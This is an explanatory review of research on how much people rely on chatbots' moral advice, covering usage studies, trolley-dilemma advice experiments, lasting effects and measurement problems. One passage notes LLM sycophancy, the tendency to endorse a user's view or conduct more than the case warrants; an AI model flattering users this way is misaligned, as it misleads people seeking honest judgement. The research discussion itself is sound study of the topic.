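# Over-reliance on AI moral advice: how it is measured, and how framing and reflection affect it

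## What does it mean to rely too much on an AI's moral judgement?

Over-reliance on AI moral advice means letting a chatbot's answer to a moral question count for more than it should. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose. They answer moral questions as readily as practical ones. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study how people use those answers, and borrow many of their methods from older research on how people use advice.

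Suppose Dana finds out that Tom, a friend on her team, has claimed expenses for trips he never took. One evening she describes this to a chatbot in four sentences and asks whether she should report him. The chatbot says yes, because the money belongs to other people and silence would make her part of the deception. It adds that most employers have a confidential channel for such reports. This answer contains a moral verdict, meaning a statement that an act is right, wrong, permissible or required. Dana files a report the next morning.

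Did she rely on the chatbot, and did she rely on it too much? Nobody could tell from that sequence of events alone.

### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something a person does. Dana trusts the chatbot if she expects good advice from it and accepts the risk that the advice is bad. She relies on it if she lets its output change her own judgement or action. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, makes the same distinction. Dana may trust the chatbot but ignore its advice because she knows Tom personally, or she may have little trust in it but follow its advice because it is midnight and she wants the matter settled. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which deals with how researchers measure both, adds that a person might put high trust in a system simply because it agrees with her, without assessing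 its advice. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor measure of reliance, which is better measured by observing what people do.

Reliance also requires that the advice change the person's judgement. If Dana had already decided to report Tom, the chatbot's yes didn't change her verdict, though it may have made her more certain or quicker to act.

Suppose the answer did change her mind. She may have deferred, adopting the verdict because the chatbot gave it. Or she may have read the line about other people's money, noticed that she had been thinking only about the friendship, and changed her view for that reason. In that case the reasons convinced her, and their source didn't matter. A rough test is to imagine removing either the reasons or the source's authority. If a bare "yes" would have moved her just as far, she deferred. If she would keep the verdict after learning that the text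 came from a source with no authority, the reasons persuaded her. Most real cases are probably a mixture.

Over-reliance means giving advice more weight than its quality, or one's own reasons for accepting it, can justify. The chatbot had only four sentences to go on, and they didn't show whether Tom had already confessed to the finance office. Its yes deserves some weight, but less than advice from someone who knows the whole story. The answer might also have been no if Dana had opened by writing how disloyal she felt. LLMs are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to endorse the user's view or conduct more than the case warrants. If the answer partly repeated Dana's own view, she would be counting her opinion twice by treating it as independent advice.

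Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, likewise treat over-reliance as behaviour rather than a feeling. They find that definitions across several disciplines also agree that it is typically unintentional, grows out of misplaced trust or expectations, and produces measurable failures of judgement or oversight. The last point fits medicine or programming better than Dana's case, because many moral questions have no agreed answer against which to count failures.

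Deferring to someone else's moral judgement can be appropriate. In *Who's in Charge?*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic and two research groups, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of children deferring to their parents. Similarly, if Dana knows that she can't think straight about Tom, it would be sensible to hand the question to a level-headed colleague. Sharma, McCain and colleagues see deference as a problem when it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not authentically her own, or with actions that go against her values. Being convinced by advice doesn't guarantee that someone is right to rely on it, because a bad argument can be persuasive if it is fluent.

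They judge reliance by the user's own values, which doesn't always give the same result as judging it by the quality of the advice. For example, a person might firmly believe in covering for friends no matter what, until a chatbot pressures her into being honest. By the standard of authenticity she has lost something, though many people would say she got good advice.

### Who asks for verdicts

People do ask AI moral questions, and the best evidence on how they ask comes from *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which sorts prompts by how much of the judging the user hands over. Its typology has four tasks: understanding oneself or others, making a normative judgement, choosing an action, and carrying it out in writing. Each task has an "oracle" role, in which the user asks for the finished answer, and another role in which the user asks for help reaching one. For normative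 judgement, the oracle role is Evaluator ("Was my manager unfair to criticize me?") and the other is Deliberator, in which the user asks what might bear on whether the criticism was fair.

Dana's question, "Should I report him?", would probably not count under Evaluator, because it asks for a decision and so makes the chatbot a Decision-maker. If Dana had asked "Am I wrong to keep quiet?", the chatbot would have been an Evaluator. The Evaluator role also includes predictions, which need not be moral. The figures below therefore cover how people hand over personal judgements in general, not only moral ones.

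An LLM sorted the prompts. Two human annotators checked a sample and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and about as well with the LLM. The public data came to about 68,000 prompts from two collections: WildChat, which holds ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, and the smaller ThoughtTrace, from 2026. The eight roles covered 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts. When users wanted to understand people or judge conduct, more than 90% of the prompts asked for an answer outright, rather than just the considerations. About half of the requests about what to do or write did the same.

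There is good evidence that oracle use as a whole is growing, but weaker evidence that requests for moral verdicts are. In WildChat, the Evaluator share of personal questions rose over time (r = 0.55, p = 0.04), but the rise was no longer significant when Cheng and colleagues measured it against all prompts. They also built a tool that 52 Americans used to donate their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. In these histories, the oracle share rose steadily across three-month periods (r = 0.80), though the correlation doesn't measure how large the rise was. The researchers highlight increases in requests for decisions and for interpretations of people, but not in requests for evaluations.

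Before seeing the analysis, the donors ranked the roles in which they used AI, and their rankings were often wrong. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most frequent, the donor had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 48% of the time, against 17% for the other roles. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent role. As a group they ranked Deliberator second, but it came second to last in their messages. After seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 thought the amount was about right. These were regular users willing to hand over their histories (932 people began the screening survey), so the percentages may not carry over to the public. Still, the errors suggest that people remember asking for help with thinking better than they remember asking for answers.

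The habit seems to depend partly on whom people think they are talking to. Cheng and colleagues had 520 participants discuss a personal decision with either an AI or a supposed fellow participant, who was actually an LLM. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. How the chatbot behaves also matters. In logs from a three-week study of 1,015 people, those whose chatbot was built to contradict them increasingly used it as an Evaluator.

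Some users want help thinking through ethical questions. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a qualitative study of users' accounts, several people described using a chatbot to step back from their first emotional reaction. Others objected to AI having any part in shaping moral or religious belief.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, found that more religious people tended to seek moral advice from chatbots more often. The study used two American samples from 2025, of 348 and 347 people. Participants rated how often they sought such advice, from never to at least once a day. That frequency correlated with how religious they considered themselves (r = 0.21 and 0.27) and more strongly with how often they prayed and attended services (0.31 and 0.33). The link held after adjustment for age, education, income, social status and politics, but it was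 modest. Religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people sought advice.

The most likely explanation is a general habit of seeking advice. People who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice more often from 13 other sources, none of them religious or artificial, and this tendency statistically accounted for most of the link between religious practice and asking chatbots in both samples. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for a smaller part, which is an attitude and so belongs with trust. Zheng and colleagues measured everything at one time, so they can't show that religious practice causes people to ask chatbots, and they don't claim that people who ask also follow the advice. Their figures are also self-reported, and Cheng's donors show how inaccurate self-reports can be.

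Sharma and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One of their scales measures "value judgement distortion potential", which arises when users delegate moral judgements to the AI. At the mild level, a user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say. At the moderate level, the AI has become an arbiter of right and wrong. At the severe level, the user systematically hands over moral judgement, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance". Anthropic's summary puts the severe level at roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations, and its chart shows about 1 in 210 at the moderate level and 1 in 70 at the mild level, or about 1 in 50 for all three combined.

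These rates are shares of all conversations, about 40% of which concerned software. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% reached the moderate or severe level on at least one of the paper's three scales, which also cover beliefs and actions. The ratings, made by Claude Opus 4.5, are rough. Over 95% fell within one level of the human rating, but that is a generous test on a four-level scale.

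In the 7,883 conversations that reached the moderate or severe level for value judgements, nearly all the users asked for the verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few pushed back on the answer. Most often they wanted a judgement on someone else in their lives. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in this sample of a user adopting a value judgement at odds with her own values, but they could have found one only if the user had expressed regret in the same conversation. Dana, for example, has already filed her report and has no reason to tell the chatbot how it went.

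### The standard experiment

To learn whether advice changed people's judgements, researchers have to control the advice. In the standard experiment, each participant reads a moral dilemma, then reads advice randomly assigned to favour or oppose an act, and then gives a judgement. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the advice, so a difference in their judgements beyond what chance would produce must come from the advice. The advice effect is the percentage of people who endorse the act among those advised for it, minus the percentage among those advised against it. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second endorse it (invented figures), the advice effect is 20 percentage points. Researchers can add a third group that gets no advice to see which of the two pieces of advice changed people's judgements.

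This design cannot show whether the advice changed any single participant's judgement, since nobody knows what she would have answered otherwise. Some experimenters therefore record a judgement before the advice and another after it, to see who changed and by how much. However, people who have just committed themselves to an answer may stick to it to look consistent, and being asked twice gives them a hint of what the experiment is about.

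The dilemmas are often sacrificial, meaning that someone can harm one person to save several. The best known are the trolley cases, which Judith Jarvis Thomson developed from a 1967 example by her fellow philosopher Philippa Foot. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the bridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which stops the trolley but kills him.

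Both cases involve a choice between one death and five. A consequence-based answer depends only on outcomes, so it favours acting in both. In a duty-based answer, some acts are wrong even when they lead to the better outcome. Many duty-based views allow the switch, because the one death is a side effect, but forbid the push, because it uses a man's body as a tool. Most people accept the switch and reject the push, so an experimenter can test advice that agrees with the common view and advice that goes against it. The experimenter has to be careful, though, because advice in favour of an act can change few people's minds when nearly everyone already approves of it.

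Trolley cases have shortcomings as a model of Dana's evening, because participants don't risk losing a friend, they are given all the facts, and many people have seen the puzzle before. The advantage is that every participant judges exactly the same case.

The standard experiment measures how much people rely on advice, but not whether they rely on it too much. A participant who was convinced by the reasons adds the same amount to the advice effect as one who simply deferred. Earlier work cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* gives some reason to suspect over-reliance, because AI advice influenced people's moral judgements even though the advice was inconsistent.

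## How far does AI advice move people's moral judgements?

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the first public version of ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five others. They asked several times on 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, starting a new conversation each time and changing only the wording of the question. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers of each kind.

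A week later, the researchers used these answers in a standard advice experiment. Each of 1,851 US residents read either the switch case or the bridge case with one of the six answers, then said whether the sacrifice was right. Some saw the answer as a screenshot of a chat with ChatGPT, introduced as "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". Others saw the same words attributed to a moral advisor, with no mention of ChatGPT. The researchers assigned participants at random to 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two sources and three versions of each answer. They excluded everyone who failed either of two questions about the advice, which left only 767 people in the analysis.

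In the bridge case the advice reversed the majority view. When ChatGPT argued for pushing the man, 63% of participants said that pushing was right, and when it argued against, 25% did. That is an advice effect of 38 percentage points. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, set these percentages beside those from a second experiment, which they ran in May 2023 with the bridge case and two of the original answers. This time the analysis covered 1,269 people, and the results were much the same. (The table leaves out the groups whose advice came without reasons, who moved about as far.)

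| Source and date of experiment | Endorsed pushing after advice to push | Endorsed pushing after advice not to | Advice effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, December 2022 | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Moral advisor, December 2022 | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| ChatGPT, May 2023 | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Moral advisor, May 2023 | 75% | 18% | 57 points |

Krügel and colleagues conclude that knowing the advice comes from a chatbot makes almost no difference. That seems right for the switch case. In the bridge case, the effect was smaller when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, by 17 points in the first experiment and 14 points in the second. The first difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), so the label may weaken the advice somewhat, though people still followed it.

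Neither experiment had a group without advice, so the figures don't show directly which of the two arguments changed people's minds. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough baseline. Before seeing any advice, 27% of its 130 participants in Japan called pushing appropriate, which is about the share of Americans who endorsed it after ChatGPT had argued against it. If the two populations are comparable, the argument for pushing accounts for nearly all of the difference between the American groups.

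After giving their judgement, participants in the 2022 experiment said whether they would have judged the same without the advice, and 80% said yes. This alone doesn't show that people fail to notice the influence, because the remaining 20% is close to the share who must have been swayed to produce the effect. The advice effect of 38 points adds together the people whom one argument moved towards pushing and the people whom the other moved away from it, so it requires only about 19% of participants, on average, to have changed their minds.

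Better evidence comes from how participants claimed they would have judged without advice, which Krügel and colleagues worked out from each reply. If participants could correct for the influence of the advice, these claimed judgements would be the same whichever advice they had read. They still differed with the advice, in both dilemmas and for both sources. The difference was smaller than in the actual judgements only for the moral advisor in the bridge case. Participants had apparently come to regard the advised view as the one they would have held anyway. Fewer participants said that others would have judged the same without advice (67%) than said so of themselves, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

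### The people the analysis left out

After making their moral judgement, participants answered two check questions, one about who had given the advice and one about what it had recommended. Fifty-nine percent got at least one wrong.

Excluding people who did not take in the advice is reasonable if the aim is to learn how advice affects those who read it. But the 38-point figure then overstates the effect of simply showing people a chatbot's answer. If everyone who failed the checks had ignored the advice, the effect across all participants would have been about 16 points (41% of 38).

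A worse problem arises if people used their own judgement to guess what the advice had been. Suppose that 200 people skip the advice, which favoured pushing for 100 of them and opposed it for the other 100. Half of each group approve of pushing, so the advice has had no effect. When asked what the advice said, each person guesses that it agreed with them, and the experimenter excludes those who guess wrong. This leaves the 50 people in the first group who approve of pushing and the 50 in the second group who disapprove, so the advice appears to have an effect of 100 percentage points. Real participants won't have guessed so uniformly, but any tendency to guess this way makes the effect look bigger than it is.

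In the second experiment, whether people passed the checks probably depended on which advice they had read. Of those who passed, 681 had read advice to push and 588 had read advice against it. If the two groups started out equal in size, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred experiments.

The researchers had registered the exclusions in advance, so they can't have chosen them to suit the result, but registration doesn't remove the bias. Asking the questions before the judgement, or analysing everyone, would have been safer. Later experiments that didn't filter people this way also found that AI advice changes moral judgements, so the effect is very probably real, but its size in the bridge case is much less certain than it appears from the percentages.

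The experiments also used an early chatbot. In their 2025 paper, Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT had learned to recognise the trolley dilemma reliably and no longer advised for or against the sacrifice. Even the participants in May 2023 read answers from the previous December. The figures show how one-sided advice affects people who read it, but they don't measure how often today's chatbots give such advice. In their first paper, the researchers warned that a developer can easily train a chatbot to handle the trolley problem with care, while everyday dilemmas are more varied and easier to miss. A chatbot may not recognise a question like Dana's, about a colleague's expenses, as a dilemma.

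### Does the change last?

The effect of advice on a person's judgement may not last. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with longer conversations and a delay. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, one that argued from duties and one that argued from consequences. Participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and gave a judgement after each discussion. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas again without AI. Of the 160 people who began, 34 dropped out and the researchers excluded two, leaving 124.

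People can give the same answer to a moral dilemma for different reasons. Someone who refuses to push the man may hold a firm rule against killing, or may not care much about the five people on the track. The researchers wanted to separate these reasons as well as count how often people approved of a sacrifice, so they used process dissociation, a scoring method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013.

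The method needs two kinds of dilemma, and Lyu and colleagues used ten of each. In an incongruent dilemma, such as the bridge case, a harmful act has the better outcome, so duty and consequences conflict. In a congruent dilemma, both count against the harmful act, as in the invented case of pushing the man off the bridge to stop the trolley from wrecking an empty car.

The scoring rests on a simple model of how people answer. With probability U, consequences decide the answer. When they don't, a rule against harm decides it with probability D. When neither decides, the person accepts the harm. Let C be the share of congruent dilemmas in which she rejects the harm, and I the share of incongruent ones. In a congruent dilemma either process leads her to reject it, so

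C = U + (1 − U) × D.

In an incongruent dilemma only the rule does, so

I = (1 − U) × D.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U = C − I, and rearranging the second gives D = I / (1 − U).

Suppose two people each reject the harm in six of the ten incongruent dilemmas. An ordinary count would give them the same score. The first also rejects it in all ten congruent dilemmas, so her U is 0.4 and her D is 1. She pays attention to outcomes and also has a strong rule against harm. The second rejects it in only six of the congruent dilemmas, so his U is 0 and his D is 0.6. It makes no difference to him whether the harm does any good. The method fails for someone who always answers according to consequences, because U is then 1 and the formula for D divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one participant for this reason.

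The conversations moved people's scores towards their chatbot's principles. Immediately afterwards, people who had talked to the duty-based chatbot scored higher on duty than the other group (d = 0.90), and the other group scored higher on consequences (d = 0.98). The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.90 means that the average member of the higher-scoring group scored above about 82% of the other group.

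Two weeks later the differences were smaller but still clear (d = 0.53 for duty and 0.73 for consequences). Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. That is fair for the consequence scores, where d fell by about a quarter, but for the duty scores it fell by about 40%. They also suggest that consequence-based thinking lasts longer, because the decline was statistically significant only in the duty-based group. This is weak evidence, since one decline can be significant and another not, even when the two don't reliably differ.

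This first study had no group that worked without an AI, so it can't show how much people would have changed just by thinking about the dilemmas a second time. The comparison between the two chatbots is still sound. Practice alone is also unlikely to explain the changes, because duty scores rose only among people who used the duty-based chatbot, and consequence scores rose only among those who used the other one.

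It is harder to say what lasted, because participants met the same 20 dilemmas in all three sessions, and someone who remembered rejecting a sacrifice two weeks earlier might reject it again just to be consistent. Lyu and colleagues think the gap was long enough to limit this, and they take the result as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. New dilemmas in the last session would have tested that better. The study shows only that answers to particular dilemmas can stay changed for two weeks after a long series of conversations (about 49 exchanges per person).

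Their second study, with 274 American participants, added a comparison group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who used the duty-based chatbot had higher duty scores (d = 0.77) and lower consequence scores (d = −0.75). Those who used the consequence-based chatbot had higher consequence scores (d = 0.67), but their duty scores hardly differed. Each chatbot therefore had its own effect, although the study had no later session to test whether it lasted.

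All participants then imagined that their local government was considering 11 policies, none of which the chatbots had discussed. They rated on seven-point scales how far they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it. The main results are indirect effects, the part of a difference in policy views that a statistical model attributes to the change in moral scores. The duty-based chatbot, through higher duty scores, lowered agreement with ten of the policies and voting intentions for all 11. The indirect effect on agreement was −0.52 points for a policy guaranteeing free choice on abortion and −0.44 for mandatory vaccination. The policies also included gun restrictions and the use of torture on terrorists, so the shift was not towards one political party. Lyu and colleagues attribute the shift to reluctance to approve any change that might violate a moral value. The consequence-based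 chatbot had no significant indirect effect through consequence scores on any policy, perhaps because people who care about outcomes still disagree about what the outcomes will be.

The policy results are weaker evidence than the results on the dilemmas. Random assignment supports a causal link from the chatbot to the duty score, but the link from the duty score to the policy view is only a correlation. Religious people, for example, might have higher duty scores and also object to abortion. If so, raising someone's duty score wouldn't necessarily change their view of abortion. An indirect effect can even be statistically significant when the groups' average policy views are the same.

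### When the advisor changes its advice

In Lyu's experiments, nobody argued the other side. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), a military field study, shows how quickly people can move back when somebody does. In the study, 62 American cadets worked with an assistant for three months in command exercises on a military course. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

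At the end, each cadet chose among five options in an imaginary war. The options ranged from one in which all the soldiers and no civilians died, with six million deaths in total, to one in which all the civilians and no soldiers died, with four million. The other three divided the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Cadets chose once on their own, again after the assistant recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, and a third time after it recommended keeping civilian deaths as low as possible.

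The first recommendation changed the choices of 30 of the 62 cadets (48%). The proportion was about the same whether the advice came from the robot (20 of 41) or the human (10 of 21). After the second recommendation, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again, and 16 returned to their original choice. On a scale from 1 (save all the civilians) to 5 (save all the soldiers), the median choice went from 2 to 3 and back to 2.

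Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 as having made a lasting change, but this is true only in the sense that their last choice differed from their first. Only one cadet in the study finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, so at least 13 of the 14 ended further from the first recommendation than they began.

The cadets went back to their initial leaning after the same assistant had told them the opposite of its first recommendation. No group got the first recommendation alone, so we cannot tell from this result whether advice wears off by itself. All the cadets also heard the two recommendations in the same order, and the second favoured their initial leaning. They may have been returning to their own values, following the latest advice, or both. The result is compatible with Lyu's, because advice may last for weeks if nothing contradicts it and still give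 way at once to an opposing argument that a person is already inclined to accept.

The cadets' written explanations show the difference between trust and reliance. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," wrote one cadet who had worked with the robot. Several others expressed similar doubts, while nobody in the human group questioned whether their advisor was capable of moral reasoning. Yet the robot changed about the same share of choices as the human advisor did. With only 62 cadets, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two, but the robot plainly had some influence.

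### Changing a judgement already made

Dana had not made up her mind when she asked about Tom. People who already hold a view might be harder to persuade. Two 2026 studies tested this by giving participants advice that opposed their first judgement.

Tamura and colleagues showed the switch and bridge cases to 56 younger adults (aged 19 to 28) and 74 older adults (aged 65 to 83). Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). The experimenter then reminded each participant of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing a counterargument. The participant read the counterargument aloud and rated the case again. GPT-4o had written the counterarguments in advance, in late 2024, and each included objections to the participant's judgement from five angles.

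About a third of the participants moved from one side of the scale to the other, 32% in the switch case and 37% in the bridge case. The difference was not significant, although the researchers had expected judgements to move less in the bridge case because it provokes a stronger emotional reaction.

These percentages can be compared with Krügel's advice effect. Let p be the share of people who approve of an act before any advice, a the share of disapprovers whom advice for the act would win over, and b the share of approvers whom advice against it would put off. Suppose that advice agreeing with a person's view changes nobody's mind. Then the share who approve is p + (1 − p)a after advice for the act and p − pb after advice against it. The advice effect is the difference, (1 − p)a + pb, which is also the share of all people who reverse when the advice opposes them. A reversal rate of 37%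 in the bridge case therefore corresponds to an advice effect of 37 points, almost the same as Krügel's 38 for ChatGPT in December 2022.

The match is partly luck. Tamura and colleagues had no group that rated the cases twice without a counterargument, and some people will move from a 3 to a 4 just because they rate a case again. Reading an argument aloud in front of the experimenter probably added some pressure. Participants learned only afterwards that a counterargument had been ready for either answer, and that the AI had not judged their answer to be wrong.

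Advice moved far fewer people in a gentler set-up, the last of four experiments on moral advice in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg (Wolff, 2026). The 356 participants first made their own choices in two sacrificial dilemmas and two everyday ones, about helping a neighbour and giving to a homeless man. They then read two sentences of advice for or against each choice and marked on a slider how likely they were to choose the same way again. The advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to an earlier participant and shown with a portrait.

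When the advice opposed their choice, people switched 13.1% of the time if it came from ChatGPT and 16.7% of the time if it came from a person, a non-significant difference. By the same conversion, the advice effect for ChatGPT would be about 13 points. Wolff's participants read only two sentences on a screen, while Tamura's read a long argument from five angles. Wolff's participants had also committed to one of two options, while Tamura's could start from a hesitant "somewhat inappropriate" and needed to move only one step.

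What the advice recommended mattered more than who gave it. In the everyday dilemmas, 35% and 25% of those who had chosen selfishly switched after altruistic advice, while 11% and 10% of those who had chosen altruistically switched after selfish advice. In the bridge case, 32% of those who would have pushed the man switched after duty-based advice, but only 5% of those who refused to push switched after the opposite advice. Wolff suggests that people accept correction more readily when it favours a widely shared norm. The everyday results support this better than the sacrificial ones. The 32% in the bridge case was ten people, and in the switch case about 13% changed their answer after each kind of advice.

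This is also hard to reconcile with Krügel's results, in which advice to push seems to have persuaded far more people than advice not to. The order of choice and advice can't fully explain the difference, because Wolff's first experiment gave the advice before the choice, across nine sacrificial dilemmas, and duty-based advice again had a reliable effect while consequence-based advice had little. The filtering of Krügel's participants may have exaggerated the effect of advice to push. Wolff also asked a different question, namely what people would do, and a person can come to think that pushing is right without being willing to do it.

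Wolff's slider ratings don show how far the advice moved people, because participants used the slider only after receiving it. Wolff reports that the ratings moved a long way towards the advice even when few people reversed their choice. But this result comes from comparing people who received duty-based advice with people who received consequence-based advice, using only the cases in which the advice opposed the first choice. Everyone given duty-based advice had therefore started on the consequence-based side, and vice versa, so the two groups' ratings would differ even if nobody had moved. Each group's average rating was still on the side of its first choice.

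AI advice moves some people more than others. In Tamura's study, 39% of the older adults reversed their judgement in the switch case and 41% in the bridge case, compared with 23% and 32% of the younger adults. Across both dilemmas, the age difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Older adults did shift further along the scale in the switch case, and in the bridge case the older adults who reversed scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who did not. Age may not be the reason, though, because only 12% of the older adults had ever used a chatbot, compared with 84% of the younger ones, and some may have found the technology unusually impressive.

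People who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their judgement in both cases, and those with little confidence in their first answer were more likely to do so in the switch case. General trust in AI made no detectable difference. Dana couldn't decide whether to report a friend, so a chatbot's answer was likely to influence her.

A reversal can be reasonable, since someone who is unsure has good reason to listen and a counterargument may contain a point they had overlooked. Tamura and colleagues say they cannot distinguish sensible updating from conformity or undue persuasion because their design had no independent standard for a good judgement.

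## How can over-reliance be identified when the right answer is disputed?

When a question has a known answer, that answer provides the independent standard that Tamura and colleagues lacked. Researchers who study factual advice record whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it, so each decision falls into one of four categories.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
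|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

*A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) states the usual scoring rule, which counts users as over-relying when they follow incorrect advice and under-relying when they don't follow correct advice.

The cells matter because accuracy alone doesn't reveal over-reliance, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show. Suppose that an AI advises someone on 100 yes-or-no decisions. She ends up with a correct answer whenever she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice:

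correct answers = right advice followed + wrong advice rejected.

If an AI is right on 70 of 100 questions, a user who always follows it gets 70 correct answers and over-relies on it 30 times. If she instead follows 60 of its 70 right answers and 20 of its 30 wrong ones, she still gets 70 correct, 60 by following the AI and 10 by rejecting its wrong answers, but she now has 20 cases of over-reliance and 10 of under-reliance.

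A person can follow wrong advice without giving advice too much weight. Someone who would get only 55 answers right on her own, and who can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, does best by following the AI every time. In the table, she still has 30 cases of over-reliance, even though she gave the advice only as much weight as its quality justified.

*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel, 2026) reports an experiment with factual questions, run in April and May 2026. It asked 462 working adults six times which of two countries had the larger population. After each first answer, an AI recommended the other country, so its advice was wrong whenever the participant had been right. Half the participants got a neutral message, and the others got a friendlier one that acknowledged their point of view and called their first answer understandable.

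The friendlier message made people switch more often, whether their first answer was right or wrong. Participants who started with the right answer gave it up 32.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the neutral message. Those who started with the wrong answer corrected it 39.4% of the time, compared with 26.3%.

The friendlier message raised switching from about 25% to about 35% of all decisions, but without the population figures, the researchers couldn't have said whether the extra switches helped. The gains and losses from those switches nearly cancelled out. First answers were right 64% of the time, and if both groups began equally accurate, about 58% of final answers were right with either message.

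### What a moral question leaves blank

In the dilemma about whether to push a man off a bridge, a researcher can count how many people followed the advice and how many rejected it, but can't sort either group into the rows of the table without knowing whether the advice was right. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, point out that there is not always a consensus on the right moral decision. Ethical theories don't resolve this, because they give opposite answers to the same dilemma and it is unclear which theory should be the benchmark.

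The choice of moral theory can reverse which answers count as over-reliance. In Krügel's first experiment, 63% endorsed pushing after ChatGPT argued for it, and 25% did after it argued against it. If pushing is wrong, the 63% over-relied, while the 75% who rejected pushing after the opposite argument relied appropriately. If pushing is right, these scores are reversed. Both percentages also include some people who didn't rely on the advice, because they would have given the same answer without it.

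Most measures of reliance, such as the share of correct advice that a person accepted, require knowing the right answer. Campagner and colleagues (2026) give a formula for one that doesn't, the share of tasks on which a person and an AI agree. But agreement can be good or bad, so this share alone can't identify over-reliance. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI* (2025), labels AI output "good" or "bad", which allows for advice that is desirable rather than correct, but somebody still has to decide which outputs are good.

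Researchers can score the factual claims in a moral answer as true or false, even when the moral question is disputed. For example, the chatbot told Dana that most employers have a confidential channel for reports. If that claim were false and her decision depended on it, she would have relied on bad information, whatever one thinks about loyalty to friends.

When the right answer is disputed, researchers have to judge people's verdicts by a standard other than correctness. They could give people contradictory advice, or advice that nearly everyone judges wrong. They could also check whether people depart from their own earlier verdicts, or ask them whether they still endorse the advised verdict after thinking it over.

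### Contradictory advice

Researchers can identify over-reliance without knowing the right answer by giving one group advice for an act and another group advice against it. One group's advice must be wrong, so anyone who would accept the advice either way would accept wrong advice if given it.

The advice effect sets a minimum for the share of such people. Imagine how each participant would answer under both kinds of advice, although the researcher sees only one of the answers. Let E be the share who would endorse the act either way, F the share who would follow whichever advice they got, and D the share who would defy it. Everyone else would reject the act either way. After advice for the act, E + F endorse it. After advice against it, E + D do. The advice effect is therefore

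(E + F) − (E + D) = F − D.

An advice effect of 38 points means that the share of participants who follow the advice, whichever way it points, is 38 points larger than the share who defy it. So at least 38% of participants would answer differently under the opposite advice. The true share could be higher, because each person who defies the advice cancels out one who follows it. With endorsement at 63% under one piece of advice and 25% under the opposite, it could in principle reach 88% (63% followers and 25% defiers), though so much defiance is unlikely.

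This fits with only about 19% having changed their minds, because followers change their minds only if the advice contradicts what they already thought about pushing, and about half of them heard advice they already agreed with.

The 38% is a safe minimum only if the two groups were alike apart from the advice they received, and Krügel's exclusions may have made them differ in other ways.

Even a sound minimum shows only that people's answers depended on the advice, not that they made an error. An undecided driver at a fork may reasonably take whichever road a passer-by recommends. Similarly, someone who can't decide about a moral question may reasonably accept advice as a tie-breaker.

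A short calculation shows when the advice should win. Let p be the probability that a person's own verdict is right, as she sees it, and r the probability that the advisor's verdict is right. If they disagree, either she is right and the advisor wrong, with a weight of p(1 − r), or the reverse, with a weight of (1 − p)r. The second weight is larger exactly when r is greater than p. With p at 0.5, she should side with any advisor better than a coin. With p at 0.9, she should reverse only for an advisor who is right more than nine times in ten. (This assumes that one of the two verdicts is right and that the advisor's mistakes are independent of hers.)

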